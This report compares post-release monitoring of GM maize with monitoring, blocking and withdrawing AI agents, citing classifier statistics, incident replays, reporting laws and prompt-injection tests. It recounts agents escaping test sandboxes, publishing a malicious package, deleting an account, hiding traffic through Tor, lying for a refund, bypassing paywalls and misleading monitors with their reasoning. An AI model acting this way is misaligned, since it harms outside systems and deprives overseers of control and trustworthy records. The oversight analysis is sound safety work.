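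A threshold is useful only if someone has to act when a result crosses it. The Girona insects have missed the 99 per cent mark for three years, and the main response has been to keep sampling them. StarLink had the opposite problem because its limit in food was zero, so a trace in a taco shell was enough to start a recall, whether or not it could hurt anyone. A better rule would set the response in advance and match it to the likely harm, for example by requiring larger refuges around Girona after a second poor result.

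It also matters who does the monitoring. Campaigners had the taco shells tested, and farmers and a university laboratory uncovered the rootworm's resistance. In Spain, the company that holds the approval for MON 810 also runs the sampling. EFSA checks the company's reports carefully and publishes blunt criticism, but doesn't collect caterpillars itself. After years of asking, it has obtained F2 screens for one of the two corn borers, but Monsanto has not agreed to use them for the other.

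## Monitoring and withdrawing agents after release

To find out whether MON 810 maize still works, researchers have to collect caterpillars from fields in Spain. An AI agent is easier to monitor because every command it runs and every message it sends passes through a computer that can log it. But several companies may each hold part of the log, and the people whose systems the agent interacts with usually see very little of it.

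### Who sees what

In the table, a tool call is a single request by an agent to use a tool, such as running a command or sending an email.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The model's developer and the company that built the agent | How separate calls fit together, and what happened afterwards |
| Reasoning | Usually the developer, since customers may see only a summary | Anything the model doesn't write down |
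| User reports | The company that sells the agent | Harm that users don't notice or that benefits them |
| Reports from affected outsiders | Whoever owns the affected system | Intrusions that the owner doesn't notice or can't trace |

An agent can do harm through steps that look harmless one at a time. Reading a customer list is routine, and so is sending an email, but an agent that does both may have leaked the list. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company can follow a whole session in Claude Code, its own coding agent, but has no reliable way to link the separate requests that its customers' agents send to its models. Each customer could link the requests from its own agents, but can't see those from other customers' agents. If a customer runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer can't see any of the requests.

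A user whose agent won a refund by lying has little reason to complain. Outsiders do have a reason, but they may not notice the problem. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about its July incidents had noticed them. People did better in the UK government's test, where a maintainer refused the agent's malicious code. AISI reports that a member of the public who also suspected the code opened it only inside an isolated environment. Even so, they had no obvious way to tell that the code came from a government test.

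### What ordinary use looks like

A monitor needs a baseline to spot unusual behaviour. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents in late 2025 and early 2026. About 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions seemed irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in the sample.

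Claude classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73 per cent. It also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and several of the riskiest groups of calls were probably security tests. Because nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, the averages give little idea of how people supervise agents that handle money or medical records.

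People had at least some involvement in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on complex ones. In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Watching and stepping in seems reasonable for code, which people can test before they use it, but a payment may go through before anyone interrupts.

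These baselines quickly become outdated. Half of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted under about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic reports in a later study of about 400,000 coding sessions that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

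### Recording and blocking

Some monitors only record what an agent did, for later investigation. Others check each action before it takes effect and can stop it. Anthropic concedes that before July 2026 it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. It has since added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

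False alarms do more harm when a monitor blocks actions than when it only records them. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of dangerous actions and 1 per cent of safe ones. In a million actions, it will flag 90 dangerous ones and about 10,000 safe ones. Reviewers will have a long list to read either way, but a monitor that blocks will also interrupt legitimate work about 10,000 times.

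Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives unusually detailed measurements of a monitor that blocks an agent's actions. In auto mode, a classifier, which is a model that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden, blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent can then try something else, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand. Auto mode replaces prompts asking the user to approve each action. Users approve 97 per cent of those prompts, probably often without reading them.

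To compare human approval with auto mode, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 prompts. They stopped only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

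The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users may be more careful. The blogger Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

In real-use sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

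### Testing the monitors on past incidents

Anthropic also ran auto mode's classifier on transcripts of the three incidents it disclosed in July. The classifier would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's and only 7 per cent of the research model's. Anthropic suspects the last figure is low because that run looked much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier's instructions allowed.

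These percentages aren't the chances of stopping each attack, because a single denial might be enough to stop an agent, or the agent might find a way around dozens. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, whereas Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have caught two of the three incidents.

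The hacking filters in Anthropic's public products would have ended all three sessions almost immediately, but testers switch them off for hacking exercises because they flag so much of the work. A separate monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident and flagged the other two. An agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic's new live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably, but the company built them after the incidents, with the benefit of hindsight.

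### Named harms and surprises

Nearly all of these monitors look for harms already identified, such as sabotage or an escape from a sandbox. They are equivalent to Europe's case-specific monitoring, like the yearly search for resistant corn borers. Even Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would have missed an agent that destroyed files inside a sealed sandbox.

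The study of tool calls comes closer to general surveillance because it grouped similar actions without deciding in advance which ones were harmful. One group involved moving containers of metallic sodium, which reacts violently with water, around laboratories. However, Anthropic leaves out any group with too few customers or calls, partly to protect privacy, so the results would not include a harm that only a few customers' agents caused.

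Developers also find surprises when they review what agents did inside the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a paywall or access token to reach data, and exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and notified the agencies.

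Surveillance also has to include places where nobody expects trouble. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes missing filters on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. Anthropic hadn't considered those platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report. The company thinks the lapse very probably did no harm, but it has raised its estimate of the February risk from very low to low, and now thinks other problems like this are more likely to exist. An outside tip revealed a separate failure on the same platforms.

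Gaps like these make a lack of known incidents weaker evidence of safety. In a review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody knew then about the January break-in by an early version of the model. The break-in happened in a test, so METR's statement about public use was still correct.

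### Duties to report

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, and sooner if someone has died or critical infrastructure has been disrupted. Many agents wouldn't count as high-risk, and in 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice meant to help them comply suggests deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

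California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Under California's definition, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it under California's law.

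A reporting deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident also doesn't lead the developer to discover it sooner. Anthropic could have met a 15-day deadline for the January break-in by reporting it in August.

Reports to a regulator may stay confidential, so outsiders often rely on voluntary disclosures. The AI Incident Database, a public log, lists the three Claude incidents under 30 July 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed them, although the earliest took place in April. Anyone using those dates to study trends would see a sudden rise in July that partly reflects when companies looked for incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

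### METR's review

METR's own investigation of Anthropic's four incidents tests that idea. Anthropic agreed to give METR an initial eight weeks, with the option to extend, and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the access METR has since received to Anthropic's internal systems.

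METR published a separate, much lighter review on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's August risk report and didn't investigate the incidents. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but it doesn't show how the company would have treated a harsher review.

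### Which agent, and whose?

An outsider who notices an intrusion may not be able to tell who is responsible. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems and disclosed it four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. In the British test, an agent used Tor, an anonymity network, to hide the origin of some of its traffic.

Many agents don't identify themselves, though most aren't trying to hide. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agents by academic researchers, found that most had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed giving agents identifiers. For instance, the company running an agent could cryptographically sign each request, and a website could check the signature against the company's published key. The website would then know whom to contact, and the company would keep a private record of which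 customer the agent was working for.

Genetically modified crops already carry a kind of identifier. Each event has a distinctive stretch of DNA where the transgene was inserted, which let testers identify the stray rice as LibertyLink 601. Unlike a rice plant, which can't remove that DNA, an agent's operator can leave off its signature. Even honest operators may have a reason to do so, because a website that recognises agents can block them all. Identifiers will probably spread faster if websites give signed agents better access than unsigned ones.

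### What a developer can take back

A developer that hosts its own model can switch it off or return to an earlier version within hours. OpenAI began withdrawing the update that made GPT-4o flatter users within days of releasing it, and spent most of that time recognising the problem. No seed company can recall a crop that fast. A company using an agent can also restrict only some of what the agent does, for example by cancelling its access to the payment system while still letting it answer questions.

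Shutting an agent down quickly can cause new problems. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave customers without a working copy. The company therefore needs a way to reverse unfinished work, and should practise using it before release.

Switching off an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Deleting Mythos 5's malicious package from the public repository wouldn't have removed it from the outside systems that had already installed it. Opus 4.7 downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account during its attack. After the British test, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had contacted, but this couldn't undo the effects of any messages people had already read.

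A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can no longer switch the model off. Anyone can copy the file, modify the model and remove its safeguards. The AI Act allows the Commission to order a recall of a general-purpose model, but an order can't erase copies on private computers. A copied file lasts as long as someone keeps it, whereas the maize, rape and beet in the ten-year British trial died out within four years. But a file doesn't spread by itself as pollen does, and people may stop using an old model when a better one appears.

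### How long an approval should last

Attackers adapt to agents much as insects adapt to Bt crops. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping an agent will follow them. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 such attacks, each tried ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.4 per cent. But ten tries at one attack are closer to a single test than to ten, and with only 72 independent tests the upper limit rises to about 4 per cent. The attacks had also been developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result is a little like a Bt crop's first season, before insects have had time to adapt.

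Attackers can adapt faster than insects, because one person can invent a trick and share it the same day. There is also no obvious equivalent of a refuge, because unsuccessful attackers don't dilute a successful attacker's knowledge and may copy the method.

An approval should therefore expire even if the agent hasn't changed. Suppose that attacks succeed at a rate *s* when the agent is approved, that this rate doubles every *d* months, and that the company will tolerate a rate of *L*. The approval can then last for:

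*T* = *d* × log₂(*L* ÷ *s*)

If attacks on an agent succeed 0.5 per cent of the time at first and the rate doubles every two months, it will reach a limit of 2 per cent after four months, so the approval should last four months. After a year without new defences, the rate would be 32 per cent. These numbers are invented, and attacks may not improve so steadily. A company would have to estimate the doubling time by commissioning new attacks at intervals.

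If a company approves an agent because users check its actions, that reason weakens as users gain experience and let it run unsupervised. The company should check how users actually supervise the agent before renewing the approval.

European consent to market a GMO lasts up to ten years. That would be far too long for an agent, and a period of months is more realistic. To keep the cost down, a renewal could focus on security and supervision instead of repeating every stage. It would still need new attacks, because repeating the original 72 would only test the agent against methods that attackers may have abandoned.
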